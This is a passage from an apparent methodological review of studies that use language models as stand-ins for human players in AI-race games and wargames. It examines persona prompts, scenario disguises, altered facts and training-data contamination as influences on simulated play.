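Claude Opus 5 came closest to the all-or-nothing play of the evolutionary model, but it switched at a different point. It went Unsafe on almost every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it also stayed Safe at 60%, where the theory predicts near-universal Unsafe play. (Pham and colleagues describe its opening moves at 10% inconsistently, but the overall rate fits Unsafe play from the start.)

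Claude Opus 5 may have picked whichever move would earn more if both companies made it. Two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at a 10% risk and much less at a 60% risk. But the model would have made the same moves if it simply considered a 10% risk acceptable and a 60% risk unacceptable.

A researcher who had used only one of these models could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one it was. They might have concluded from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that companies race even when the likely result is ruin, from GPT-5-nano that they barely race at all, or from Claude Opus 5 that a credible warning stops them. Without the human benchmark, the researcher could not have told from the models' play which conclusion to believe.

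Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, which people have not played. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84% to 87%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies increased. This is weak evidence about whether regulators should limit the number of competitors, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. GPT-5-nano did resemble people in one respect, choosing Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of moves) than when it was in the lead (20%).

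### People varied far more than any one model

At each level of risk, some people played Unsafe almost all the time, others almost never, and the rest were spread out in between. Each language model stayed within a much narrower range.

To compare whole sequences of moves, Pham and colleagues used a program that groups similar races without preset categories. The program found eleven common patterns in both players' moves and the gap between the players over the first five rounds. People's play included all eleven. But 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly Safe patterns, and nearly all of the two Claude models' play fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was erratic, and about half of its play fit none of the eleven.

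The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify who had produced a sequence. It correctly identified 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's sequences but only 33% of people's, because different people played like different models.

Some of this gap comes from the design. The comparison had 340 human records and only 60 for each model, so people had more chances to appear in every pattern. More importantly, 60 records from one model are closer to one person playing 60 times than to 60 people. Each model also played only copies of itself, while people played strangers with other habits. GPT-5-nano therefore rarely had to respond to a reckless rival, as a cautious person sometimes did.

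Mixed pairs could behave quite differently. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired different models in the prisoner's dilemma, any larger model stopped cooperating when its partner was the small Llama model, which usually defected. A race game between a Gemini player and a Claude player might therefore not produce a rate halfway between their separate rates.

Even so, other studies suggest that models' choices do vary less than people's. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found this in rock-paper-scissors, where people used several rules of thumb, some repeating a winning move and others abandoning it. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies comparing models with people, cites a simulated market in which models also varied less than human traders.

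### Why matching the human average proves little

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%, but this similarity does not show that the model is the best stand-in for people. An average of about 55% could come from players who all toss a coin, from a mix of reckless and careful players, or from players who copy their rivals. The difference matters for policy because forcing one company to play Safe would make its rival safer if the rival copies, but not if it tosses a coin.

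Pham and colleagues tested which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight. For GPT-5.4-nano it carried only 7%, and the model's moves were hard to predict from any of the facts tested. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, at 51%, but it played Unsafe less than half as often as they did, and a different model came closest to their average play.

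The 48% is a share of a small amount of predictive power, because people's moves were only slightly easier to predict than GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 also appeared to respond strongly to its rival, but only because both copies played Unsafe at low risk and Safe at high risk, so each copy's last move indicated the risk level.

Among both people and models, winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points for people and about 20 for models. The game guarantees this pattern, because Unsafe moves are the only way to get ahead, and the winner of a two-company race has therefore always made more of them. Players choosing at random would show the same pattern, so it is not evidence of whether models behave like people.

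### Did the players understand the game?

A player can make legal moves every round without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested a model's understanding by asking it about the rules, the scores and the state of play. All 685 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that was not one of the seven they compared with people.

| What the questions asked | Correct answers |
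|---|---|
| Payoffs in a single round | 100% |
| The rules | 97.4% |
| The final score | 53.3% |
| The current state of the race | 37.0% |
| The state after the next moves | 22.2% |
| Expected payoffs | 16.7% |

Qwen could reproduce the rules but usually failed to give the current state of the race or the value of a strategy. When the researchers supplied correct arithmetic, its accuracy on questions about the game rose from 52% to 76%. In actual races, giving Qwen a card showing the consequences of each move raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. Almost all of the difference arose after the first round, as small changes altered the rest of the race.

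These results are a good reason to test comprehension, but they are weak evidence about the seven models. Claude Opus 5 should have no trouble with arithmetic at this level. Smaller models such as GPT-5-nano and the Flash-Lite versions of Gemini are harder to judge, especially if they answer without much reasoning. The human participants had all passed a comprehension test, but nobody has reported one for the models they were compared with. GPT-5-nano could therefore be indifferent to risk on principle or because it misunderstood the game.

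### Were the models repeating what they had read?

The seven models played Unsafe at rates ranging from 17% to 83%. If they had all learned the same story, in which rivals cut corners until disaster strikes, they should have played alike and mostly Unsafe. None of the seven followed the evolutionary model's predictions at all three levels of risk, so there is no sign that they were repeating this branch of race theory. But each could still be repeating something different.

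GPT-5-nano seems to follow a safety norm. At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is by far the better choice whether the rival always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, yet the model chose it on only one move in eight. But it isn't generally reluctant to act selfishly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games whose moves had neutral names such as Option J and Option F. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5-nano cooperated just 1.5% of the time, less than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time there, but was among the most reckless players in the AI race.

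The two games have different payoffs, but that makes GPT-5-nano's caution more puzzling, because two Unsafe players in the race earn more per round than two Safe ones. A likelier reason is the wording. The names Safe and Unsafe tell the player which move a responsible company would make, and both the writing on AI safety and the model's post-training favor that move. (Persona prompts and reworded versions of the game also changed how models played.)

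The Gemini models come closest to the familiar story of a race to the bottom, although they chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose. At a maximum risk of 90%, they still chose it more than half the time, even though two companies that always do so can expect about 7 points each instead of 59. But people did the same without being told that the game was about AI, so AI scenarios aren't needed to explain a tendency to race under these rules.

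Game theory textbooks are another possible source. They teach that a player should choose a move that has a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and in each separate round of this race that move is Unsafe. Models do apply this lesson when a game looks like an exercise. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), they chose the theoretically correct move about 91% of the time across 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs. A player who applied the lesson round by round would choose Unsafe even at a 90% maximum risk, as the Gemini models often did. But the Gemini models may simply have failed to weigh the final setback, and human players may have made the same mistake.

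Post-training probably explains part of the variation, because the developers all draw on much the same public text. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Over time, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% to 1.5% across OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. Changes in public writing about game theory would not explain these opposite trends, but changes in the companies' private choices of training data might, so post-training is not the only possible cause.

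A comparison of models before and after post-training supports this explanation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured how well 120 such pairs of open models predicted about 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other repeated games. The version without post-training did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The post-trained version did better in one-shot games and in the first round of most of the repeated games. The researchers conclude that post-training teaches models how people ought to act, which predicts behavior poorly once players start to retaliate and hold grudges.

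They tested how well models predict people, and a model that does this well may not play like them. But moves in an AI race depend heavily on what the rival has just done, and post-trained models made their worst predictions in games of that kind. The models without post-training were also trained on text about arms races and game theory, yet they predicted people better. That training text may also include a good deal about how people actually behave.

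Researchers could apply Shapira and colleagues' method to the moves of the 340 people who finished the race game, using open models before and after post-training. If only the post-trained versions overestimated how often people played Safe, post-training would be the likely cause. If both versions overestimated how often people raced, the training texts would be the main suspected cause.

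## Do persona prompts make players more independent of what they have read?

Each language model's play in the AI race game varied much less than people's. A natural remedy is to prompt each copy with a different persona, such as a cautious engineer or a reckless founder. The players then can't all follow the same script, so agreement among them would seem to be better evidence.

A persona prompt may not make a player more independent, because it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Models learn how hawkish ministers behave largely from what people have written about them, so the persona may only select which part of that writing the model repeats. The persona may also imply which move to make, since a model told that it loves risk can choose Unsafe with little regard for the payoffs.

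Researchers might want personas to make players more varied, more like people, or more independent of the published narratives. Achieving one doesn't imply achieving the others. For example, the characters in a novel can be varied without resembling any real group of executives.

### One sentence can decide how a model plays the race

Pham and colleagues gave players in their AI race game one of six risk personas, ranging from very cautious to very bold. They adapted the six levels from a standard test in which people choose among gambles. The rules and payoffs stayed the same.

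| Model | Rise in Unsafe play from the most cautious to the boldest persona |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 percentage points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |

The persona affected GPT-5.4-nano's choices far more than the danger in the game did. Without a persona, its Unsafe rate barely changed when the maximum risk of a setback rose from 10% to 90%.

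By contrast, people's own choices in the gamble test did not predict how they played. The correlation was −0.015, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Every group, from the most cautious to the boldest, played Unsafe between 49% and 62% of the time on average.

The two results are not directly comparable because the test measured an attitude people already had, while every prompt included a persona describing how the model should behave. People instructed to play a daredevil might also change their moves a lot. Pham and colleagues therefore describe the persona as a strong instruction, not as evidence that a model has a stable taste for risk.

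Persona prompts change play so much that a researcher can produce almost any result by choosing the mix of personas. In races among three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe on about 3% of moves with the two most cautious personas and 99% with the two boldest. If 55% of the players were bold and 45% cautious, the average would be 56%, the same as the human rate in the two-company game. That match would result only from the researcher's choice of mix.

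### Personas and the effect of falling behind

Personas also changed how Unsafe play varied with a company's position in the race. The table shows the share of GPT-5-nano's moves that were Unsafe in races with three to five companies.

| Persona | In the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Two most cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Two intermediate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
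| Two boldest | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With a cautious persona or none, the model took more risks when it was last than when it was in the lead. With the other personas, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues warn against concluding that winning makes bold executives reckless. Positions were not assigned at random, and companies get ahead by making Unsafe moves. Once a persona makes those moves common, the leaders will mostly be players who were already making them. The reversal could therefore appear even if being ahead had no effect on the next move.

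Researchers could settle the question by randomly starting otherwise identical players ahead or behind and comparing their next moves. They would also need to vary the persona and the actual risk of a setback separately, because the table combines races at all three risk levels. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference once the persona was set.

### Pacifists, sociopaths, doves and hawks

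Two wargame studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about personas. Lamparth and colleagues found that changing the simulated players' backgrounds in their Taiwan crisis game made no significant difference. They then described everyone on a team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and the teams' choices still did not differ significantly.

Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They gave each leader a dove or hawk persona and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, in four when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and in 14 with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be random, but the jump to 14 is too large to be chance.

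The games' designs help explain the disagreement. In the Taiwan game, a single model wrote the discussion for a whole team, and its characters rarely disagreed even when the prompt stressed that they should. The teams also chose from a fixed list of actions. In Hogan and Brennen's game, each leader received a separate prompt and described its plans freely.

"Pacifist" also describes a character, whereas Hogan and Brennen's personas set a policy. Crimsonia's hawk was to unify its people "even if it requires starting a war", while its dove was to avoid war at all costs. The hawk's instructions thus permitted the outcome the researchers were counting. The experiment shows that models act on goals like these, but not that they can work out what a leader with a hawkish temperament would do.

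Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, found that personas had little effect in a board game similar to Risk until the researchers added a further step. They selected 50 very different personas from a pool of 175,000. A language model read a persona and set priorities, such as whether to attack the strongest player, and software chose moves according to those priorities. When the model set the priorities directly, they varied little from one persona to another.

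The differences became much clearer when the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula turned its answers into priorities. But the researchers chose which answers led to which priorities, so some of the link between personality and strategy came from them and not from the model.

### When a role outweighs the payoffs

A persona can also stop players from responding to the incentives a researcher wants to study. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four small open models play an environmental policy game. An industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or whether to regulate. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favored all four players making the harmful choice. This was a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own move.

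Players with personas describing their motives almost never reached that outcome, even when given the full payoff table. With the table but no personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models never did.

This result is limited because the harmful outcome required the activist not to campaign, so an activist who stayed in character could prevent it while the other three players followed their payoffs. Also, players without personas received only an instruction to act strategically, which may have drawn their attention to the numbers.

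Without personas, the models did not reliably follow the payoffs either. In the other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs favored the environmentally friendly outcome, Qwen2.5-32B without personas reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 17% when it could see them. A player who followed the payoffs would have done well in both sets of scenarios. Seeing the payoff table may have led the model to play as if the selfish-looking move were always correct, which it could have learned from textbook examples. If so, the model was relying on learned patterns both with and without a persona.

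### Do personas restore human variety?

Personas can make simulated players more varied. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of online societies, each with 100 members, and controlled the mix of personalities. Societies with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions and were less divided into separate camps. But a wider range may not match the people the personas are supposed to represent, so researchers also need to compare the personas with those people.

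Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each respondent and answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had answered. Real people with the same profile often disagree, but the models' answers depended more on the profile, which explained 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. The models' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they were imitating (0.26 and 0.28).

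Running the same prompt again added only 12% of the variation that remains among people after accounting for their profiles. The models also tended to rely on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question, such as concern for the environment when the question was about climate. Giving players a risk persona in an AI race game is an extreme case, because "cautious" means nearly the same thing as "Safe", the name of one of the moves.

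Suchecki and Florès also withheld the three most influential details from GPT-5-mini's profiles. Without them, its answers became more alike on average, with the share giving the most common answer to a question rising from 45% to 55%.

Giving a model more information about each person helps less than one would expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that were each given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins.

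| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

This accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, and even random answers scored 62.9% on it. The extra data made the twins somewhat better at telling people apart, but hardly more accurate. Their answers were closer to those of personas built only from demographics than to those of the people themselves, which Peng and colleagues treat as evidence of stereotyping. The twins also varied less than people on 154 of 164 measures.

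*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), however, reports that richer and more realistic profiles bring the overall distribution of simulated personalities closer to human norms. This is compatible with the results for digital twins, because a distribution can look right even when simulated individuals answer differently from the people they represent. The source of the detail also matters. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites research in which simulated populations moved further from real outcomes as a language model invented more attributes for them.

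Personas built from interviews have produced the most encouraging result. Peng and colleagues describe a study that gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The models predicted these people's answers to a well-known American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they took it again. But the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews covered the survey's questions. The survey may also have been in the models' training data.

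A researcher who needs only the overall distribution may do better without individual personas. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a language model predicted where users would click first on a screen. In 96% of tasks, simulating the participants one at a time gave a less accurate distribution than using a single persona for the whole population. The individual personas also gave less diverse open-ended answers. The single persona had serious limitations too, so this is more a warning about individual personas than a recommendation to use a single one.

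### Fitting personas to how people play

Personas work better when researchers choose them for how well they predict human moves. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one unit less than the other earns a bonus. A good choice depends on how far ahead the other player is thinking.

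Manning and Horton wrote personas with different depths of reasoning and found the mix that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in a game. They checked the mix on variants of the game and then on four new games, where its prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of the same model without personas.

For a much larger test, they defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the personas assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the model did without them, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Personas based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types could match people in one version of the original game but did not carry over to others.

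Researchers could use the same method for AI races by fitting a mix of personas to the human moves at two levels of setback risk and testing whether it predicts the moves at the third. It would make sense to fit the personas to moves rather than personality tests, because the human players' risk attitudes barely affected how they played. Even personas that matched those attitudes would probably exaggerate the differences between players.

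Manning and Horton deliberately put a theory of human reasoning into their personas. This was safe because they judged the results against new human choices. It would be circular for a researcher to write personas that weigh speed against safety as a race model assumes, and then count the personas' agreement with that model as support for it.

### What a persona leaves in place

Even a very detailed persona does not appear to make a model independent of published research. Peng and colleagues tested their twins for the default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic, published version of the experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new version. The twins had the same personal data in both, so Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result in training. Other differences between the two versions could explain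 the result, but some of the other studies also found that twins followed the literature when it made a clear prediction.

Forgetting is difficult to simulate with a prompt. Cohen (2026) points out in the essay *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even the best-informed policy expert draws on less information than a language model does, and that people forget things in ways nobody fully understands. A researcher could write a persona who has never heard of *AI 2027*, but the model would only be acting as if it hadn't read the story, and could keep its expectations about how rivals behave.

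Realistic personas could even reintroduce the narratives about AI races. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reviews work suggesting that a coherent personal history makes a persona more stable and more like a real person. For the head of an AI company, that history would probably come from speeches, interviews and magazine profiles, which describe the person as a competitor in a race.

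A country's name can act as a persona without any description, as the gap between North Korea and the United States showed in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark. But a name's effect can differ between studies. Elbaum and Panter cite an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

Personas can therefore make players more varied and, with careful fitting, more like people, but there is no good evidence that they make players independent of the published narratives.

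### When a persona is a fair experimental variable

Personas are still useful for studying what an instruction does. For example, a government might want to know whether an AI adviser told to be cautious changes its advice as the danger grows. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that personas are experimental factors, not harmless formatting.

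A useful experiment would vary both the persona and the payoffs. With the payoffs invented earlier for RAND's race model, a country whose rival is certain to hold back should accelerate when the shared cost is 1 and hold back when it is 3. Cautious and bold players could face both costs. If the cautious players always held back and the bold ones always accelerated, the personas would have determined the result. If both groups accelerated less at the higher cost, they would be responding to the cost despite their different roles. That would show they weren't just acting out a stereotype, though they might still be applying textbook game theory.

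The experiment would also need a version with no persona and one with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as a remark about where the company has its offices, because any added text can change a model's play. If the neutral sentence lowered Unsafe play by 10 percentage points and the cautious persona lowered it by 12, the persona's caution would account for only about two of those 12 points.

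Pham and colleagues included a neutral sentence of this kind in their design but reported no results for it. The large difference between their cautious and bold personas is still informative, since both groups received a persona sentence, but comparisons with the no-persona version are harder to interpret. Suchecki and Florès dealt with prompt length differently. They either deleted details from a profile or kept the lines and marked them as not recorded, and got similar results.

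Researchers should also test several wordings of each persona. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven wordings per scenario and found an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, with as many as five in some. A result from a single wording may be weak evidence about cautious executives in general.

Researchers could test whether a player's moves are predictable from its persona by giving another model the persona and the names of the available moves, but not the payoffs or the course of the game. If that model predicts the player's moves almost as well as a model given all of this information, the game has contributed very little to them.

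Researchers need to know whether a persona has produced the intended trait or just a different style of answering. Bin Tareaf used a questionnaire to check that each model expressed its assigned personality, and added a neutral topic to every simulated society. Answers on that topic showed that one apparent disagreement between models came from their style of answering, not their views. A race game could include a similarly unrelated choice, such as which of two equally good offices to rent. If bold players consistently preferred the second option there too, their Unsafe moves might partly reflect a habit of picking the second option listed.

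## Can a scenario or a model be kept apart from the published narratives?

A persona prompt leaves both the scenario and the model's training text unchanged. Researchers who want more independent players can try to change one or the other. They can disguise the scenario, alter its facts, or compare the model's play with human results that could not have been in its training data. They can also use a model trained only on text older than the published narratives.

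### Renaming the players

The lightest disguise removes a game's name and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the prompt never named the game or mentioned prisoners, and players answered with a single letter for blue or yellow. A model can still identify the game from its payoffs, however, and models recognized most of the strategic games in the audit by *The PIMMUR Principles*.

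Simulations of history need further precautions, because the countries' names reveal how events turned out. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 play the countries in the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. Each country had a profile of its leadership, armed forces, resources, past conflicts, policies and public mood. The countries could seek alliances, sign treaties, mobilize or declare war. To keep the models from reciting history, the researchers renamed the countries and changed some minor facts.

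They also ran the First World War game with the real names. Higher scores in the table mean that play matched history more closely.

| Model | Alliances, disguised | Alliances, real names | Declarations of war, disguised | Declarations of war, real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Claude 2 | 60.7 | 97.4 | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 97.4 | 7.8 | 13.2 |

With real names, all three models scored the same on alliances, and no countries signed non-intervention treaties, though disguised countries often did. GPT-4 scored lower on declarations of war with real names because its players declared almost all the wars of the whole conflict, while the researchers scored only those of the first weeks.

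The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the disguise. The players with real names were also told to replicate history, and the researchers scored them after two rounds instead of six. Runs with real names and no such instruction would show the effect of the names alone.

It is also unclear how well the disguise worked. Hua and colleagues credit GPT-4's high score to reasoning, since a player can work out from the profiles that two countries with a common enemy should ally. But a model that can work this out may also be better at recognizing Europe in 1914 behind the disguise. In one of GPT-4's seven runs, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary, which a player reciting history would not have done.

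Other results look more like repetition. In one version, the researchers replaced the assassination that started the crisis with a sunny, uneventful day. The familiar blocs still formed in all three runs, and every country had mobilized by the fifth round, although none declared war. In another version, they cut Germany's forces to about a third and tripled France's. This made no clear difference to either country's readiness for war, though we would expect players weighing their chances to react. Each version was run only a few times, and the profiles described old grudges, so the players may have been following their prompts instead of their training.

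Hua and colleagues also tried to change what GPT-3.5 had learned about the First World War. They gave it extra training on 108 examples about an invented past in which the war never happened. If the players' choices depended on what the model had learned about 1914, some of the new games should have ended peacefully, but world war still broke out. The researchers conclude that the simulation may not depend on the training data.

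This conclusion is too strong. The model had read far more about the real war than those 108 examples, and a player who did not recognize the disguised countries had no reason to apply the invented history to them. Even a player who had forgotten every fact about 1914 could have learned from other texts that assassinations and rival alliances lead to war. Changing the names can hide which war the game is based on, but the situation still resembles the start of a war.

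Even if the companies in an AI race game are called A and B, a model may still recognize the scenario from the shrinking lead, the worried safety team and the government that wants to win. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models can infer a scenario and draw on prior knowledge of it even when the prompt leaves out identifying details.

### Eight stories for the same race

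Pham and colleagues disguised their AI race game more thoroughly. They kept its rules but told it through eight different stories and replaced the names Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. A small Qwen model played 768 races.

In the technology story, the model never chose the unsafe move at any level of risk. In the other stories, it chose the unsafe move between zero and about a third of the time. The largest difference between a story and an abstract version of the game was 34.0 percentage points.

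The stories made no difference to the opening moves, and play diverged only once there were earlier rounds to react to. To measure a story's direct effect, Pham and colleagues took recorded moments from races and asked for a single new move, without letting the answer affect later rounds. The largest difference in this test was 16.7 points. In live play, one changed move alters the next prompt, which can change further moves, so small effects can build up. But the two tests measure different things, so we can't conclude that this build-up accounts for half of the 34 points.

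The letters labelling the moves also mattered. Play differed from the abstract version in six of the stories when P stood for the safe move, and in none when Q did. A player who understood the game should have played the same way under either labelling, because only the letters had changed. However, the researchers alternated the letters between repetitions instead of trying both in each one, so other differences between repetitions may have contributed to this result.

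The biggest limitation is that the model did not understand the game. In a separate comprehension test, it correctly updated the state of the race only 12.5% of the time and calculated the final score correctly 17.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence that the model's output depends on the prompt, not as evidence about strategy. The technology story is the closest to an AI race, so a model repeating stories about reckless rivals should have raced in it. The model never did, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't repeating such stories, because it couldn't follow the race.

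A better experiment would use a model that passes the comprehension test and run every story with both assignments of the letters. Stories probably affect models' choices in other games too. Pham and colleagues cite Robinson and Burden (2025), who found that models' choices in a prisoner's dilemma varied substantially with the topic, characters and setting.

A researcher should also avoid changing several things at once. The PIMMUR auditors disguised Heider's balance theory, made the players talk to each other and gave them varied personalities. Together, these changes lowered the share of balanced outcomes by 26 percentage points. When the auditors added the changes one at a time, conversation had almost no effect and varied personalities lowered the share by 14 points, so hiding the theory seems to account for only the remaining 12.

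Disguises are most useful when researchers compare disguised play with undisguised play. Take the invented payoffs for RAND's race model and a rival that is certain to hold back, so that accelerating pays at a shared cost of 1 but not at 3. Suppose players accelerated at these rates, which are also invented:

| Version of the game | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Described as an AI race | 90% | 85% |
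| Disguised | 88% | 30% |

Players given the disguised game respond to the cost, while players told it is an AI race barely do, so the description of an AI race is outweighing the payoffs. If players of the disguised game had also accelerated 85% of the time at the higher cost, the result would be hard to interpret, because they might have seen through the disguise, misunderstood the payoffs, or preferred one of the moves.

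### Changing the facts until the story no longer fits

Researchers can change the facts of a familiar story, rather than hide it, so that following the story becomes a mistake. League and Dawson came across this possibility in their Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812. Invading that year whatever the circumstances strongly suggests that the player was following the historical record. But they mention the result only briefly and don't say how many games they ran or what instructions the players had. Something in the setup could also have pushed France toward Russia.

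League and Dawson propose a more systematic test. Researchers would start with a scenario that matches history exactly and gradually change it to find the point at which a model stops following the historical course. They would also vary how much the player knows about the game world. League and Dawson expect a player with detailed information to be more likely to try something new.

They connect the 1812 result to an older line of research. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task that language models did well. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82, but a model that relies on familiar sums may answer 81, as in ordinary arithmetic. Other tasks used a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of the Python programming language that counts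 from one instead of zero.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

A model might also fail because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers added comprehension checks. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers 20 for 18 has understood the rule, so a wrong sum is more likely to come from the base-10 arithmetic it learned in training.

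The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones should be able to add in base 9 easily. But League and Dawson published the 1812 result in 2026, so models may still follow a familiar plot despite their better arithmetic.

The method needs some adjustment for games. An altered sum has one correct answer, so a recited answer is visibly wrong. A move in a crisis is clearly wrong only if the payoffs make it so. Each change to the scenario therefore has to change which move is best. Wu and colleagues required their altered tasks to differ from the usual version, but not to be absent from the training data. A researcher who rewrites a well-known AI scenario can't assume that nobody has published a similar variation.

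An AI race has no historical record to depart from, but a published scenario could take its place. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company has stolen the leading company's AI and is close behind. Researchers could ask simulated players to run the leading company and change the facts as follows:

| Facts given to the player | Response to the facts | Response that follows the familiar story |
|---|---|---|
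| The theft succeeded and the rival is close behind | Depends on the payoffs | Accelerate |
| The theft failed and the rival is three years behind | Use some of the lead for safety work | Act as if the rival were close |
| The rival has stopped, and inspections cannot miss a violation | Hold back if the shared cost exceeds the gain from being first | Accelerate in case the rival cheats |
| Rushing now makes progress slower, because rushed systems have to be rebuilt | Do not rush | Accelerate |

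Unlike the first row, the last row can separate the two kinds of player, because rushing no longer brings any advantage there. If a player can correctly explain that rushing slows it down and then rushes anyway, it isn't basing its choice on the facts of the game. The row in which a player stops rushing would indicate how strong its habit is.

A player that holds back in every row may also be repeating a published narrative, since *AI 2027* has a "slowdown" ending, or it may be cautious because post-training favors caution. The researchers would need a second set of changes that makes caution the mistake, such as a delay that leaves a dangerous system running.

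### Results that the model has not seen

Researchers can also keep the scenario as it is and use a model that could not have learned the human results. Pham and colleagues did this with seven models, because the results of the human race game came out too late to be in the training data. If one of those models had matched people closely, memory of the results could not have explained it. The human data are now public, so future models may train on them, which would make the same comparison weaker evidence.

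Training cutoffs are also inexact. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one. Their own model, meant to be trained only on text from before 1914, gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a multivolume publication that the library catalog dated by its first volume. Modern training data could have a similar problem when someone updates a web page without changing its date.

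Even with a perfect training cutoff, a new scenario can follow an old plot. Suppose researchers invent a game about two companies developing fusion reactors and run it with human players next month. The leader's advantage is shrinking, investors are impatient, and an engineer asks for more tests. The game would be absent from every language model's training data, but that data would include stories in which the leader then skips the tests. If the human players skip them too, a language model could predict the result without considering the payoffs. Its forecast would be correct, but it would not show that the payoffs in a race model explain the choice.

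*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models could not easily have succeeded in its prisoner's dilemma tournaments through memorization, because they faced unfamiliar and partly random opponents. After a round in which it received nothing and its opponent received five points, one model reasoned that cooperating next time would earn less at first but could lead to a better relationship and a higher total.

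This is good evidence that the player was not replaying a stored game, since no text contained that opponent's unpredictable moves. But the idea that cooperation pays off over time is also the standard lesson of writing on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the player could still have been applying a learned rule to each new turn.

A safer option is to keep the human results private, and ideally the instructions too. A model can't have trained on records that never left the researchers' computers. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the results. Once the researchers publish them, later models can learn them, so each set of results works only for models trained before its release.

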